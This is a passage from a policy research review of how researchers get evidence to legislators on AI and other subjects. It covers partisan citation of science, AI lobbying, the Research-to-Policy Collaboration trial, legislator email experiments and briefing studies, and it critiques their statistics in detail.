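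Jacobson and colleagues conclude that academics can get both parties to listen to them on specific issues. That is plausible, but a sample this small could miss a real difference between the parties. The result is also harder to interpret because it combines academics with think tanks, and Scott and colleagues cite evidence that lawmakers trust university research more than research from think tanks and advocacy groups.

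### Four state AI laws

The same study traced how four AI laws passed between 2019 and 2022. The first, in Idaho, dealt with software that helps courts decide whom to release before trial. The original bill required proof that these tools were free of bias. Opponents disputed that racial bias was a problem, and legislators argued over whether anyone could produce such proof. The sponsor, a Republican, dropped the requirement and kept a rule opening the tools' documents to public inspection, with no exception for trade secrets. The amended bill passed unanimously.

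Direct channels are meant for cases much like this one, since a researcher could have told the sponsor early on what a bias test can and can't establish. But expertise wasn't the main force behind the bill. The head of the American Bail Coalition, a trade group for bail insurers, helped draft it, and these insurers lose business when courts release defendants without bail.

The best comparison is between two Colorado bills. In 2021 the legislature debated a bill on insurers' use of AI in pricing. No academics testified. Insurance associations, chambers of commerce and insurance agents opposed the bill or wanted radical changes, while twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. It passed on a party-line vote. A year later, six academics testified for a bill restricting the use of facial recognition by police and schools. Only two witnesses opposed it, and some Republicans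 voted for it.

Too much else differed between the two bills to credit the academics. The second bill dealt with public bodies instead of private business, and an association of police chiefs asked for a pause on new purchases. The opposition came from an industry group and Clearview AI, a young company with little lobbying experience. In Illinois, a 2019 bill that made employers tell job candidates when AI would assess their video interviews got through its House committee with no witnesses and still won bipartisan support. When an amendment two years later required some employers to report the race of applicants and hires, a small group of Republicans voted against it.

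In these cases, bills about transparency, notice and consent drew support from both parties, while bills about racial discrimination tended to split them. It would be a mistake for a channel to protect its popularity by avoiding questions about discrimination, because researchers can measure it in many AI systems and legislatures should be able to ask about it. It seems better to take questions from both parties and give each the same technical answer, even when only one side will like it.

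Jacobson and colleagues think early openness to bipartisan work is fading as AI becomes tied to issues that already divide the parties and as developers' lobbying becomes better organised. They studied only regulations that passed, so they can't show how often partisanship stopped a bill.

### What each party cites

Citation records avoid flattering survey answers because they show what people did. The largest study, *Partisan Disparities in the Use of Science in Policy* by Furnas, LaPira and Wang, circulated in 2024 and was published in *Science* in 2025. It combined a database of policy documents with another of 122 million scientific publications. It covered 49,345 congressional committee reports and hearings, along with 191,118 documents from 121 think tanks with a clear ideological leaning.

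The share of policy documents citing at least one scientific paper rose from about 5% in 1995 to nearly 30% in 2020. Documents from committees under Democratic control were almost 1.8 times as likely to cite science as those from committees under Republican control. Left-leaning think tanks were more than five times as likely to cite it as right-leaning ones.

Furnas and colleagues adjusted for the committee and the year, because committees cover different subjects and citation grew over time. They also looked at committees that changed party control. A switch from Republican to Democratic control brought an average of 188 extra citations to science in the next two-year Congress, and they found no similar jump in the two Congresses before the switch. This is fairly good evidence that party control itself makes a difference.

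The parties also cite mostly different papers. Only about 5% of the papers that congressional committees cited were cited under both Democratic and Republican control, and the overlap between left- and right-leaning think tanks was about the same.

Differences in the problems Democrats and Republicans work on don't fully explain their different use of science. The researchers used software to pair documents from opposite sides that had very similar content. The left still cited more science, and documents from the same side still drew on more similar papers.

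Another explanation is that Republicans trust scientists less. In a survey of about 3,500 political elites and public servants, 96% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans trusted scientists at least partly to produce unbiased and accurate knowledge. About 61% of Democrats rated the National Academies very trustworthy on public policy, against 23% of Republicans. An expert panel run on the Academies' model would therefore start out less trusted in Republican offices, even if its membership were balanced. The survey can't show that distrust causes the citation gap, though. Republicans may trust scientists less partly because they expect the findings to favour Democratic policies.

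Two further explanations are harder to rule out. Scientists may do more research that is useful to Democrats, in which case the gap starts with the supply of research. The gap may also partly reflect which witnesses Democrats choose rather than what members read, because hearing records include what witnesses submit and the majority has most of the control over who testifies. IFLScience's *Dramatic Differences Exist In How Republicans And Democrats Use Science When Policymaking* reports that the effect was clearest in the House and in documents from committee meetings, which fits the second explanation.

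### Research that both parties cite

A follow-up study, *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential* (Furnas and Wang, 2026), examined the small overlap among papers with at least two policy citations, since a paper with only one can't be bipartisan. Of these papers, 6.7% had citations from both sides. When the party labels were shuffled at random, with the number of citations to each paper kept the same, the share was 14.1%. The actual overlap is therefore about half what it would be if party made no difference.

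Bipartisan citation was especially low in computer science, at only 20% to 25% of the level expected by chance. The data on Congress end with the term that finished in January 2021, before most members had thought much about AI, so this may have changed. Still, the finding suggests that lawmakers' use of research can be partisan even on technical subjects.

Papers that both sides cited were more prominent among scientists, less likely to be preprints, and older, typically around ten years old when a policy document cited them. That is a serious problem for AI, where a ten-year-old paper describes systems that nobody uses any more. If agreement across parties usually forms around research that is about a decade old, lawmakers who need to act on new AI findings will have to rely more on the person explaining them and on whether other teams have repeated the result.

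Even a paper that both parties cite may not have changed any decision. Furnas and Wang note that the two parties may read the same paper differently or use it for different purposes. Citation records also miss advice that nobody cites, and much evidence about AI appears in company reports and test results, which databases of scientific papers probably don't cover well. A channel that worked perfectly might produce almost no citations in these records, so citation counts are a poor way for a funder to judge one.

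### Competition for attention

Researchers have to compete for lawmakers' attention. State legislators had introduced 1,346 AI bills by June 2026. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counted 150 AI laws that states passed in 2025, up from fewer than 10 in 2020. The count includes only laws whose text contains the phrase "artificial intelligence", so it is probably too low. California passed 20 of the 2025 laws, while Missouri and Rhode Island had never passed an AI law.

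Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). That is about $243,000 for each of the 535 members of Congress, or two and a half times what TechCongress pays a fellow for a term. The comparison is rough because lobbyists spend part of their time on the executive branch.

Lobbying spending kept rising in 2026. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, the most of any Big Tech company, as Gold (2026) reports in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*. For the same quarter, Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) gives $2.15 million for the chipmaker Nvidia, $2.11 million for Anthropic and $1.53 million for OpenAI, from the companies' own filings. Those filings total $5.79 million. The $7.5 million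 in the headline comes from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, which counts a 61% rise in the combined total in a year. The companies' figures aren't exactly comparable, because Nvidia uses a tax code definition of lobbying and the other two use the lobbying law's definition.

Some of this lobbying is about subjects that a technical channel would also cover. OpenAI's contacts with Congress and the executive branch dealt with cybersecurity evaluations of its most advanced models and frameworks for safety oversight. An outside researcher could help an aide judge what such an evaluation shows, but the company will usually have more of the data.

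Issue One (2026), an advocacy group, counted 324 lobbyists working for six large technology and AI companies in the second quarter of 2026, or about one for every 1.65 members of Congress. Many of them also handle tax, trade or privacy, so the count overstates the lobbying devoted to AI. Still, the Government Accountability Office's team for all of science and technology has only a little over 100 staff.

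Hearings give a more direct measure of whom Congress listens to, at least in public. Stanford HAI counted five witnesses at AI-related hearings in 2017, 18 in 2022, 131 in 2023 and 102 in 2025. Their backgrounds have changed as well:

| Congress | Academia | Industry | Government | Other, including nonprofits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–18 | 26% | 13% | 35% | 26% |
| 2019–20 | 35% | 19% | 17% | 30% |
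| 2021–22 | 19% | 28% | 25% | 28% |
| 2023–24 | 25% | 27% | 15% | 33% |
| 2025 | 15% | 37% | 10% | 38% |

The fall in academics' share of witnesses after 2024 coincided with Republicans taking control of both chambers. This fits the state survey, in which Republicans gave more weight to companies. But Republicans also controlled both chambers in 2017–18, when academics outnumbered industry witnesses two to one. Those early shares are based on few witnesses, and companies have since taken over most of the work on the largest AI models, so committees of either party now have more reason to call them.

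Averages also hide differences between committees. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied a Senate Judiciary subcommittee's 2023 and 2024 hearings on AI oversight and found that participants "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry". Across all AI hearings in those two years, industry supplied only 27% of witnesses. Either this subcommittee was unusual or Leach counted ties to industry that a witness's job title doesn't reveal.

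In 2025 these percentages amounted to about 38 witnesses from industry and 15 from universities, and not all of the 15 would have been technical researchers. With so few places, most researchers who want to inform Congress will have to go through staff.

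## The randomised trial that matched researchers with congressional offices

Most researchers who want to inform Congress need an introduction to staff, and one programme has tested such introductions in a randomised trial. Crowley and colleagues randomly assigned congressional offices working on child and family policy to either the full Research-to-Policy Collaboration or lighter support, and did the same with researchers in the field. As far as they knew, it was the first such experiment in Congress. Because the trial followed the researchers as well as the offices, it also provides the only randomised evidence on the return direction, from Congress to researchers.

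### From an office's needs to a researcher's answer

The scheme starts with an interview in the legislative office. *Impact and Optimization of the Research-to-Policy Model* (Crowley, Supplee and colleagues, 2023), a funding proposal written before the trial, lists three questions for the aide who covers the subject: how the office would like to prevent the problem, how researchers might be of value to its work, and how that work might have implications for future research. The last question gives the office a way to inform research before the programme has chosen any researchers.

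Programme staff then recruit researchers through professional societies and record their expertise. Researchers get six one-hour training sessions by video on the legislative process, the lobbying rules and how to build trust with an office. The training includes a practice session with real legislative staff. In the three weeks before researchers and aides meet, programme staff interview the office again, since its priorities may have changed. They pick researchers by expertise, available time and, where possible, a link to the member's district.

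The researchers travel to Washington for the meetings. Immediately afterwards, they and the programme staff rank the office's requests by urgency and name someone to follow up. An office might ask for a summary of studies, a speaker for a briefing, a witness, or comments on draft bill text.

*Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact* (Scott, Crowley and colleagues, 2024) describes an unusually extensive collaboration. Programme staff interviewed aides on the committees responsible for renewing the main federal law on child abuse prevention. Researchers wrote a policy brief and spoke at briefings in both chambers, and committee staff who attended later invited them to testify. A Senate committee then asked for comments on the proposed text. The House passed the bill in May 2019 with more money for prevention. The case shows how answering one request can lead to another, though nobody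 knows what the bill would have contained without the researchers.

### The pilot and what it cost

The programme first ran for eight months in the 2015–16 Congress with ten offices, which made 79 requests. According to *Bridging Public Health Research and State-Level Policy*, 37% of requests were for reviews of ways to prevent a problem and 23% were for summaries of its causes. Most requests were therefore for existing knowledge, which a researcher can supply much faster than a new study.

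About 30 researchers spent 288 hours on these requests, or 29 hours per office. Training took each of them about six hours, and those who went to Washington spent another 27 hours on average. This is a lot to ask of volunteers, especially if their universities give them no credit for it.

The developers put the cost at about $1,600 per office and $444 per request. These can't both be averages of the same total, because ten offices at $1,600 come to $16,000, while 79 requests at $444 come to about $35,000. The figures are best read as a rough sign that the scheme is cheap compared with a fellowship. If the $1,600 leaves out the researchers' time, adding that time at $60 an hour would more than double the cost per office.

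### How the trial worked

Ninety-six offices and 226 researchers agreed to take part in the trial, which ran in the 2019–20 Congress. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Evaluation of the Research to Policy Collaboration Model (RPC)*, a copy of the trial's registry record, lists 48 offices and 151 researchers in the full programme and 48 offices and 75 researchers as controls. Control offices received publicly available research material, and control researchers received conventional training materials but no introductions to offices.

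The team surveyed aides and researchers in early 2019 and again about six months later. They also read the bills the offices introduced in the six months after the programme began in April 2019.

| Group | Outcome | Full programme compared with controls |
|---|---|---|
| Offices | Value placed on conceptual use | 7% higher (p = 0.04) |
| Offices | Value placed on instrumental use | No significant difference (p = 0.77) |
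| Offices | Value placed on tactical use | No significant difference (p = 0.36) |
| Offices | Introduced any child and family bill | No significant difference |
| Offices | Introduced at least one such bill with research language | 23% more offices |
| Offices | Introduced at least one such bill without it | 21% fewer offices |
| Researchers | Knowledge of lobbying rules | Rose, but fell among controls |
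| Researchers | Belief that policy work improves their own research | Rose, but fell among controls |
| Researchers | Contact with policymakers | No significant fall, but fell among controls |

Every office in the trial had volunteered, and the team had looked for members with a record of sponsoring child and family bills. The results therefore apply to offices that already wanted help. They can't show whether an introduction would affect an uninterested office, and that case is needed to distinguish a lack of contact from a lack of political will.

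### What changed in the offices

The 7% difference is small. If control offices had averaged 4 on the five-point scale, the others would have averaged 4.28. A p-value of 0.04 means that a difference at least this large would turn up about 4% of the time if the programme had no effect. That is just below the usual 5% cut-off, and the team tested three kinds of use, which made a false positive more likely. If the reported figure isn't already adjusted for this, a common correction for three tests would require a p-value below 0.017. The aides had also just received months of help from the programme that was surveying them, so some may have answered generously.

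The trial found no difference in instrumental use, which gives little support to the hope that a matching scheme will lead directly to better decisions. Crowley and colleagues suggest that the programme encourages open-ended discussion more than answers to specific policy questions. That's plausible, but a trial with fewer than 50 offices in each group could also have missed a modest effect. The trial also found no sign that the programme encouraged tactical use, but it could have missed a modest effect there too.

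The result on bills measures only their wording, though it doesn't rely on what aides say about themselves. Coders counted a bill if it cited scientific evidence, gave statistical results or called for new studies, among other signs. A bill that merely orders an agency to commission a study would therefore count the same as one a researcher had helped redesign.

Adding research language to a law doesn't always improve it, either. The funding proposal notes that "evidence-based" appears 122 times in the US Code, often without a clear meaning. It also criticises a child welfare law that requires studies to show statistical significance, although methodologists widely discourage relying on p-values alone.

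The developers' group analysed 27,703 state bills and found that those that became law were about 25% to 27% more likely to include research-based language, according to *Evidence use in child welfare policy tied to legislative success across states* (Buttikofer, 2026). The language may not be why they passed, since a sponsor with experienced staff and many allies is probably more likely both to cite research and to get a bill passed. Even if it did help bills pass, that wouldn't show that the resulting laws were good.

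Offices in the full programme were no more likely to introduce a child and family bill, though they should have done more work on the subject if expert help works as a subsidy, as one theory holds. The help seems to have changed how they wrote bills they would have introduced anyway. It may still have increased the hours they put into each bill, but nobody measured that.

### 23% more offices, not 23% more bills

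The trial's best-known number has changed in retelling. Crowley and colleagues' manuscript compares the share of offices in each group that introduced at least one bill with research language, but one of the developers restates the result as 23% more bills in Penn State's *Connecting researchers and legislators can lead to policies that reflect scientific evidence*.

The full programme could have had more offices that introduced a bill with research language, but fewer such bills in total, than the control group. The offices introduced 405 child and family bills in the six months, and 108 of them had research language. Suppose 35 offices in the full programme introduced one of these 108 bills each, and 25 control offices introduced the other 73. The programme would then have more offices with a research bill, but fewer than half as many such bills. This split is unlikely, but the reported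 result doesn't rule it out.

Even the correct version is ambiguous, because "23% more" could mean 23 percentage points or a share 1.23 times as large. The manuscript's percentages fit a total of 92 offices. If each group had 46, the first reading means that about 35 offices in the full programme introduced a research bill, compared with 25 in the control group. The second reading gives about 33 and 27, a gap that a simple test wouldn't find statistically significant. The first reading is more likely, because the developers call the result significant in *To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking, Bring Researchers and Policymakers Together*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. Either way, the headline result is a difference of roughly six to ten offices.

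A trial of this size has a good chance of detecting only very large differences, of around 26 percentage points. Small trials that find a significant effect tend to overestimate it, so a repeat would probably find a smaller one.

The choice of outcome adds some doubt. The funding proposal and the registry record both describe counting research use in bills and official statements over a full year. The manuscript instead reports whether each office introduced any bill that used research within six months, and gives no results for official statements. A yes-or-no measure makes sense when most offices introduce only a few relevant bills, but a team with several possible measures is more likely to find one that shows an effect. The protocol in the registry, *Evaluation of the Research to Policy Collaboration Model* (2019), is dated November 2019, seven months after the programme began, so it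 can't establish what the team had chosen beforehand.

The programme's developers also designed the trial and helped analyse it, which is common for new programmes but makes independent replication more valuable. They also lead a larger trial with 300 participants in state legislatures, described in the ClinicalTrials.Veeva registry record *Testing Strategies to Improve Substance Misuse Prevention Research Use in State Policy*. They have tested research emails to state legislators as well, but those involve much less personal contact.

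### What changed for the researchers

Results were more consistent for the researchers than for the offices, with all three outcomes favouring the programme. But much of the difference comes from decline among the control researchers, whose knowledge of the lobbying rules, belief that policy work would improve their research and contact with policymakers all fell. Crowley and colleagues link this to a political climate in which many scientists felt under attack. Some of the fall might also have happened in any year, if researchers tend to sign up for such a scheme when their enthusiasm is highest.

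The paper's abstract says researchers advanced their engagement, but the results show only that the programme stopped it from falling. Part of that effect may also be automatic, because the survey measured how often researchers had dealt with policymakers and the programme arranged meetings between them. To learn whether the programme had created a lasting habit, the team would have to count the contacts researchers made on their own after the programme's support ended.

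The most relevant result for the return direction is researchers' belief that policy work improves their own research. It suggests that they got something back from the meetings, but it isn't evidence that anyone chose a new question, changed a study design or applied for a different grant. A researcher could sincerely report a benefit after learning to explain existing work more clearly. The trial therefore supports only the early part of the return direction, in which researchers hear what lawmakers need and come to value it.

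The developers also report that researchers from marginalised racial and ethnic groups benefited most. About 84% of the sample was white, which leaves around 35 people across both arms of the trial, perhaps a dozen of them controls. The finding is a good reason to recruit widely and test the effect again in a larger trial, but it is too uncertain to base a programme on.

### What observers saw in the meetings

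Guillot-Wright and Oliver observed the programme during the trial. Their paper, *Improving the Influence of Evidence in Policy Creation*, draws on 72 interviews with aides, researchers and programme staff, and on observation of 24 meetings between researchers and aides. Both are among the trial paper's many authors, but they had no part in running the programme.

Most participants liked the programme. Aides valued access to rigorous research, including articles behind paywalls, and researchers were pleasantly surprised by how much the aides knew. But Guillot-Wright and Oliver concluded that aides' attitudes to evidence hadn't changed. This conflicts with the survey, in which offices in the programme placed a higher value on conceptual use. The interviews covered fewer people and had no control group, so they could easily miss a shift of a few tenths of a point. But the team had said in its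 funding proposal that it would give relatively more weight to qualitative findings, so the survey finding looks tentative even by the team's own standard.

Guillot-Wright and Oliver also found no long-term relationships between researchers and aides, although the programme was meant to create them. Programme staff arranged the meetings, kept the conversation on track and sent the follow-up material, so aides came to know the staff instead of the researchers. One researcher wondered whether the work "just sort of disappears into the ether of the Hill".

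This isn't necessarily a failure, since one go-between is easier to stay in touch with than dozens of specialists. But it makes the channel less direct, and researchers who never hear what happened to their answers learn little about what lawmakers need. The relationships are also lost when the programme's staff leave. A funder who wants a lasting channel should pay for permanent go-betweens and require them to report back to the researchers.

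Some problems were more ordinary. Aides confused the programme with the Congressional Research Service, and both sides complained that there were too many people in the room. Some aides wanted to discuss subjects the researchers hadn't prepared for, and one researcher had only a week's notice. The programme required the training at first but later only encouraged it. It also replaced most of the live sessions with recordings, which one staff member said most researchers didn't watch.

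### The Texas version

A team in Texas adapted the scheme for the state legislature, which meets for 140 days every two years and typically receives 7,000 or more bills. The team emailed 68 legislative offices, signed up 21 and matched them with 45 researchers. The early steps transferred well, but the short session left little time for meetings and planning, so the team prepared material in advance. It had planned in-person meetings between researchers and offices, but switched to video because of the COVID-19 pandemic. This was the first version that the original developers didn't run, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to copy the scheme. The Texas version had no control group of offices, so there is no way to tell from it whether the scheme changes what legislators do.

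The trial's surveys contain some of the best evidence of how weak communication from legislatures back to researchers usually is. Before the matching began, Texas offices rated how often they had eight kinds of contact with researchers, on a five-point scale. Calling on researchers to testify averaged 3.85, while working with them to identify research priorities averaged 2.33, the lowest of the eight. Yet researchers tended to agree that their work considered policymakers' needs, with an average of 3.64 out of 5. They may well have tried to consider those needs, but they must often have had to guess what they were.

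*Preparing public health researchers to interact with state-level legislators* (Menendez, Roebuck and colleagues, 2025) evaluated the Texas training. Among 59 researchers, average self-reported policy knowledge rose from 24.8 to 30.3 out of 35, while confidence in dealing with legislators' staff rose less, from 32.3 to 33.7 out of 40. Thirteen people attended a six-hour session in person and 46 watched about two hours of recordings, and the two groups' gains did not differ significantly. Participants chose their format and no untrained group took the surveys, so this is only modest evidence that short online training is enough. The recordings spent just two minutes on the difference between advocacy and lobbying, which seems too little for AI researchers whose employers lobby on the same bills.

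### What an AI version would need

No trial has tested the scheme on AI policy. Its steps should transfer to AI policy better than its results, because the developers chose a subject with support in both parties and decades of research behind it. AI bills attract far more lobbying than that subject does, and the relevant science is newer.

Suppose an aide to the Senate Commerce Committee is drafting a bill on model evaluations, which are tests of what an AI system can do. The bill would require developers to show that a new model doesn't help amateurs make a pathogen. The aide asks, "Do these evaluations work?" No researcher can give a useful answer, so the go-between asks who would run the tests, what would follow from a bad result and when the committee will vote. The aide says that companies would run the tests, an agency could block a model's release, and the committee will vote in three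 weeks. The go-between then changes the question to "What must a company's test show before an agency can rely on it?"

The aide should send this question by email, so that the answer falls under the lobbying law's exemption for written replies. If a private foundation pays for the scheme, the request should come from the committee, and the answer should be available to all its members.

The go-between now needs a small team, perhaps someone who has run such tests, someone who is good at getting around a model's safeguards, and a biologist who knows where amateurs fail in the laboratory. Three people are probably enough, given the complaints about crowded meetings. If one of them works for an AI company, another should have no stake in the company's success and should get a chance to respond. All three should tell the aide about their employers, their funders, and any signed agreement that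 limits what they can say about a model.

Finding these people may be harder than finding child welfare researchers. Scott and colleagues ran 23 quick experiments on how to get researchers to join and respond. Messages that advertised the benefits of taking part mostly failed or backfired, while invitations from colleagues in the same field worked better. An AI scheme should therefore ask respected researchers to recruit their peers, and give participants recognition that their employers will count.

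One way to test whether a model gives dangerous help is to set people a harmless task that requires similar skills, and let half of them use the model while the others use only a search engine. Suppose each group has 50 people, and 14 succeed with the model compared with 10 without it. The success rate is 8 percentage points higher with the model, but the margin of error runs from about 9 points lower to 25 points higher. A company could truthfully report "no significant increase" even if its model helped amateurs a great deal.

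The researchers would therefore advise the aide not to write "no significant increase" into the bill, since a company could pass by testing very few people. The bill should instead specify how large an increase the test must be able to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 28%, a company would need about 440 people per group, compared with about 80 per group for a rise from 20% to 40%. The researchers can explain this trade-off, but the committee should decide how much extra risk to accept. They should also warn that the result applies only to the version tested, so the bill needs to specify when a changed model must be tested again.

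All of this should fit on two pages and reach the aide well before the markup. A call should follow, so the aide can test possible wording on the researchers. At the pilot's rate of 29 hours per office, serving 100 offices would take 2,900 hours of researchers' time, or about a year and a half of full-time work for one person. AI specialists are expensive, so a scheme that relied on volunteers might end up with mostly those whose employers are happy to pay for their time.

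The aide will probably ask whether a cheaper test could predict the result of the large one. If nobody knows, the question should go to researchers and funders, with the committee's permission and without details that reveal its strategy. The original scheme includes asking offices about future research, but none of its seven steps makes anyone responsible for getting that research done. A version for AI research should make someone responsible for that and for reporting the answer to the committee, even if the first bill has failed and the aide has left.

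A trial of an AI version should also drop research wording as its main outcome, because any bill that ordered a study of AI could score well. Technical experts who don't know which offices had help could instead judge whether each bill's definitions and testing requirements would work. The trial would also need to follow the matched researchers for at least two years and check their grant applications and publications for questions that came from a legislative office.

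## Randomised trials of briefings and emails to legislators

One field experiment on AI policy tested which kinds of email about AI get a response from legislators' offices. Other trials have randomised emails and face-to-face briefings on health, veterans' affairs and education. These trials include more legislators than most studies of Congress can, and they recorded what offices did instead of relying on self-reports. But most of them tested very brief contact, and they measured clicks, social media posts and signatures on bills, not the quality of legislation.

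### Six emails about AI

Schiff and Schiff (2023) report the AI experiment in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*. In late 2021, they and a leading AI think tank emailed more than 7,300 state legislative offices, nearly all of them. Each office received one of six versions of the email, chosen at random.

Some emails told a story, some offered neutral facts with a fact sheet, and the control emails gave only the think tank's background and a link to its website. Each approach came in two forms, one about technological competition and one about ethics. One story described Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition, and the other described growing competition between the US and China. All six emails invited the office to a webinar for state legislators that December.

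The researchers measured engagement by counting clicks on the material, webinar registrations and webinar attendance. Compared with the control email, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%. The researchers conclude that stories engage legislators as well as expertise does, even on a subject as technical as AI. The ethical and economic versions also did equally well, regardless of the legislator's party.

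The percentages are relative to the control group, so they can make small differences look large. If 5% of the roughly 2,430 control offices engaged, or about 122, the other two groups would have had about 156 and 163 engaged offices, a difference of seven. Chance could easily produce that difference, so there is no sign that stories work better than facts. But with numbers like these, the trial also couldn't rule out a real gap of a percentage point in either direction.

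The comparison with the control email is harder to interpret because control offices had less to click on. Some of the increase may be because a fact sheet about AI is more inviting than an organisation's home page. Clicking a link also takes a second, while attending a webinar takes much longer, so a measure that includes both will mostly reflect clicks.

For a researcher seeking a first meeting, the result still suggests opening with a memorable case and keeping the technical detail for later. Whose story it is may matter, though. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers’ attention* describes a series of trials on substance use. In the first two, legislators clicked on a fact sheet more often when the sender told a personal story or explained what had led them to study the subject. In later trials, telling someone else's story didn't help and sometimes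 reduced engagement. An AI researcher might therefore do better to explain what they saw when they tested a model than to retell a case from the news.

Schiff and Schiff also found that well-staffed legislatures engaged much more, as did legislators in states that had not yet passed any AI law. The staffing result is a problem for anyone building a channel, because the legislatures with the fewest staff probably need the help most. A service that waits for offices to reply will work mainly with those that already have people to read its emails.

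The experiment took place about a year before the release of ChatGPT, when emails about AI were still fairly unusual in state capitols. Legislators' offices now get many more of them. The two framings may also no longer appeal equally, since Jacobson and colleagues think state AI policy has become more partisan.

No later randomised trial of AI outreach to legislators seems to have appeared. Rutgers (2024) announced a project on whether state legislators with scientific training could pass research on AI bills to their colleagues, but it doesn't seem to have published results. Princeton CITP's *The State AI Policy Forum* describes a newer channel where state legislators can learn about AI from academics who don't advocate for particular bills. The organisers could test it fairly cheaply by assigning places by lottery whenever too many legislators apply.

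### Opening an email and acting on it

A trial on childhood adversity shows that an opened email can mean little. Purtle, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *Partisan differences in the effects of economic evidence and local data*, tested emails to state legislators about experiences such as child maltreatment. One version included economic evidence and data from the legislator's own state, a second included only the state data, and a third included only national data.

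According to *Local economic data encourages legislators to open emails—but only Democrats* (2022), a news report on the trial, the first version had a 42.6% higher view rate than the second and a 20.8% higher rate than the third. These figures imply that state data without the economic evidence had a view rate about 15% lower than national data, so local detail isn't a reliable way to get attention. More importantly, the version made no difference to how many legislators clicked on the policy brief or asked for a consultation, so a funder who looked only at view rates would have overestimated the first version's success.

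Email opens and clicks are also hard to count. Some mail programs load images automatically, which tracking software can record as an open, and security filters sometimes test links before anyone has seen them. Randomisation spreads these errors evenly between groups, but the totals are still unreliable.

### Up to 75 emails during the pandemic

Scott and colleagues tested a much longer email programme, the SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement (SCOPE). They randomly assigned 3,034 state legislators on health committees to receive its emails and 1,016 to receive nothing. Over about a year from spring 2020, the first group and their staff got up to 75 emails, each linking to a short fact sheet on a subject such as mask wearing, drug use or violence.

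Legislators' needs had some influence on the emails' topics. When several policy staff in the Research-to-Policy Collaboration asked about the same topic, the team treated it as timely and asked researchers to write about it. Each email went out under the name of the researcher who wrote it, so a legislator or aide could reply to them directly. The programme then helped schedule meetings and provided a facilitator.

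The team used software to count original posts on legislators' social media accounts that were about COVID-19 and contained any of roughly 200 research phrases, such as "data shows" or "representative sample". Legislators who got the emails wrote 24% more of these posts (95% confidence interval 4% to 48%), or about 789 extra posts over 16 months. If every legislator in the group received all 75 emails, each extra post took nearly 300 emails, not counting those sent to staff.

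Emails cost little to send, so that rate may be acceptable. But about 70% of legislators wrote no such posts. The trial also didn't check whether the posts were accurate, so a legislator who wrote "data shows" before a false claim would have counted as a success.

Scott and colleagues also found that posts with terms for data and analysis rose by 67%, and posts with research-based concepts, such as risk factors, rose by 28%. The paper's abstract describes the first group as "technical language", with statistical methods as its example. However, posts in a separate category for research methods fell, by an amount that was not statistically significant. The results therefore don't show that the emails made legislators' language more technical in general.

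The abstract reports a 31% fall in posts about producing or sharing new knowledge. This seems to be an error, because the results table gives a rate ratio of 0.31, which means a 69% fall. The simple averages were 0.05 posts per legislator with the emails and 0.08 without, a fall of nearly 40%. These posts were very rare and the team examined eight categories, so the fall could be due to chance.

If the effect is real, it matters for the return direction, from legislators to researchers. One explanation Scott and colleagues offer is that legislators who regularly receive finished answers may come to think the existing research is good enough. On AI, that could reduce demand for the tests that don't exist yet. Researchers who send fact sheets about AI could guard against this by stating what nobody knows and what it would take to find out.

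Each mailing led to an average of two substantive exchanges, such as a meeting, a set of questions or an invitation to testify. That is about 150 exchanges across 75 mailings, a decent result for a small team, but only one for every 1,500 legislators who received a given mailing. Because the control group got no emails, it is impossible to tell whether the personal contact mattered or an ordinary newsletter would have worked as well.

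### Fifteen minutes with a staffer

Face-to-face briefings are closer to what a direct channel would provide. In early 2015 Adam Zelizer, a doctoral student at Columbia University, started work as an unpaid intern for a southern state legislature's veterans caucus, a bipartisan group of members interested in veterans' affairs. *Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer, 2018) describes briefings by a caucus staffer, and an interview in the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise* (2022) shows that the staffer was Zelizer. The briefings therefore came from an outside expert working in the legislature for a session, much like an embedded fellow.

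Zelizer wrote one-page reports on 16 veterans' bills. One bill concerned a state scholarship that capped credit hours. Students training to be military officers reached the cap up to two semesters early because they take extra courses, which the bill would have exempted. The report on this bill covered the current law, the problem, the proposed change and its cost of at least $200,000 a year.

For each of 76 members of the lower house, Zelizer randomly selected four of the 16 bills and discussed them with the member in a meeting of about 15 minutes. The design is efficient because it compares each member's response to the briefed bills with the same member's response to the other 12. All 76 agreed to meet, and 74 did so in person.

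The main outcome was cosponsorship, which means adding one's name to a colleague's bill. Members cosponsored 13.5% of the bills they had heard about from Zelizer and 8.1% of the others. The difference is 5.4 percentage points, or 5.0 after adjusting for differences between bills and between members. The result is often reported as a 60% increase in support, which is correct but sounds more dramatic than five points.

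In the interview, Zelizer summarises the effect as one extra cosponsor for every 20 legislators. That rate is for a single bill, and each meeting covered four, so the 76 meetings produced about 15 extra signatures, or one for every five meetings. That seems quite good for a 15-minute conversation.

The briefings might have worked only by reminding members that a bill existed. Zelizer argues against this because the effect was about the same whether or not a bill reached the floor, where every member presumably hears of it. A stronger test would have included meetings in which the staffer only mentioned a bill and asked the member to look at it.

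### A flawed bill

One of the 16 bills contained a serious drafting error, which its sponsor admitted and later corrected. Members whom Zelizer had briefed on the bill were 16 percentage points less likely than other members to cosponsor it and 17 points less likely to vote for it. Of the members who were not briefed, 93% voted for it.

This is probably the most encouraging result from these trials, because it suggests that legislators used the information to judge a bill and didn't just respond to a friendly visit. But the result is fragile because it rests on one bill that Zelizer singled out afterwards, and only the difference in votes was statistically significant, on a one-sided test. A technical channel for AI would exist largely to catch errors of this kind, so the finding deserves a proper test.

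On the ordinary bills, the briefings mostly gained cosponsors among members who already tended to cosponsor the sponsor's other bills. In *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, Zelizer (2018) concludes that information caused polarisation, since likely supporters cosponsored and likely opponents did not. This fits the theory that expert help mainly lets sympathetic legislators do more, but the evidence is mixed. The pattern was clear when Zelizer measured members' tendency to support the sponsor from the same session's bills, but weaker and not significant when he used the previous session's bills, which the briefings could not have affected.

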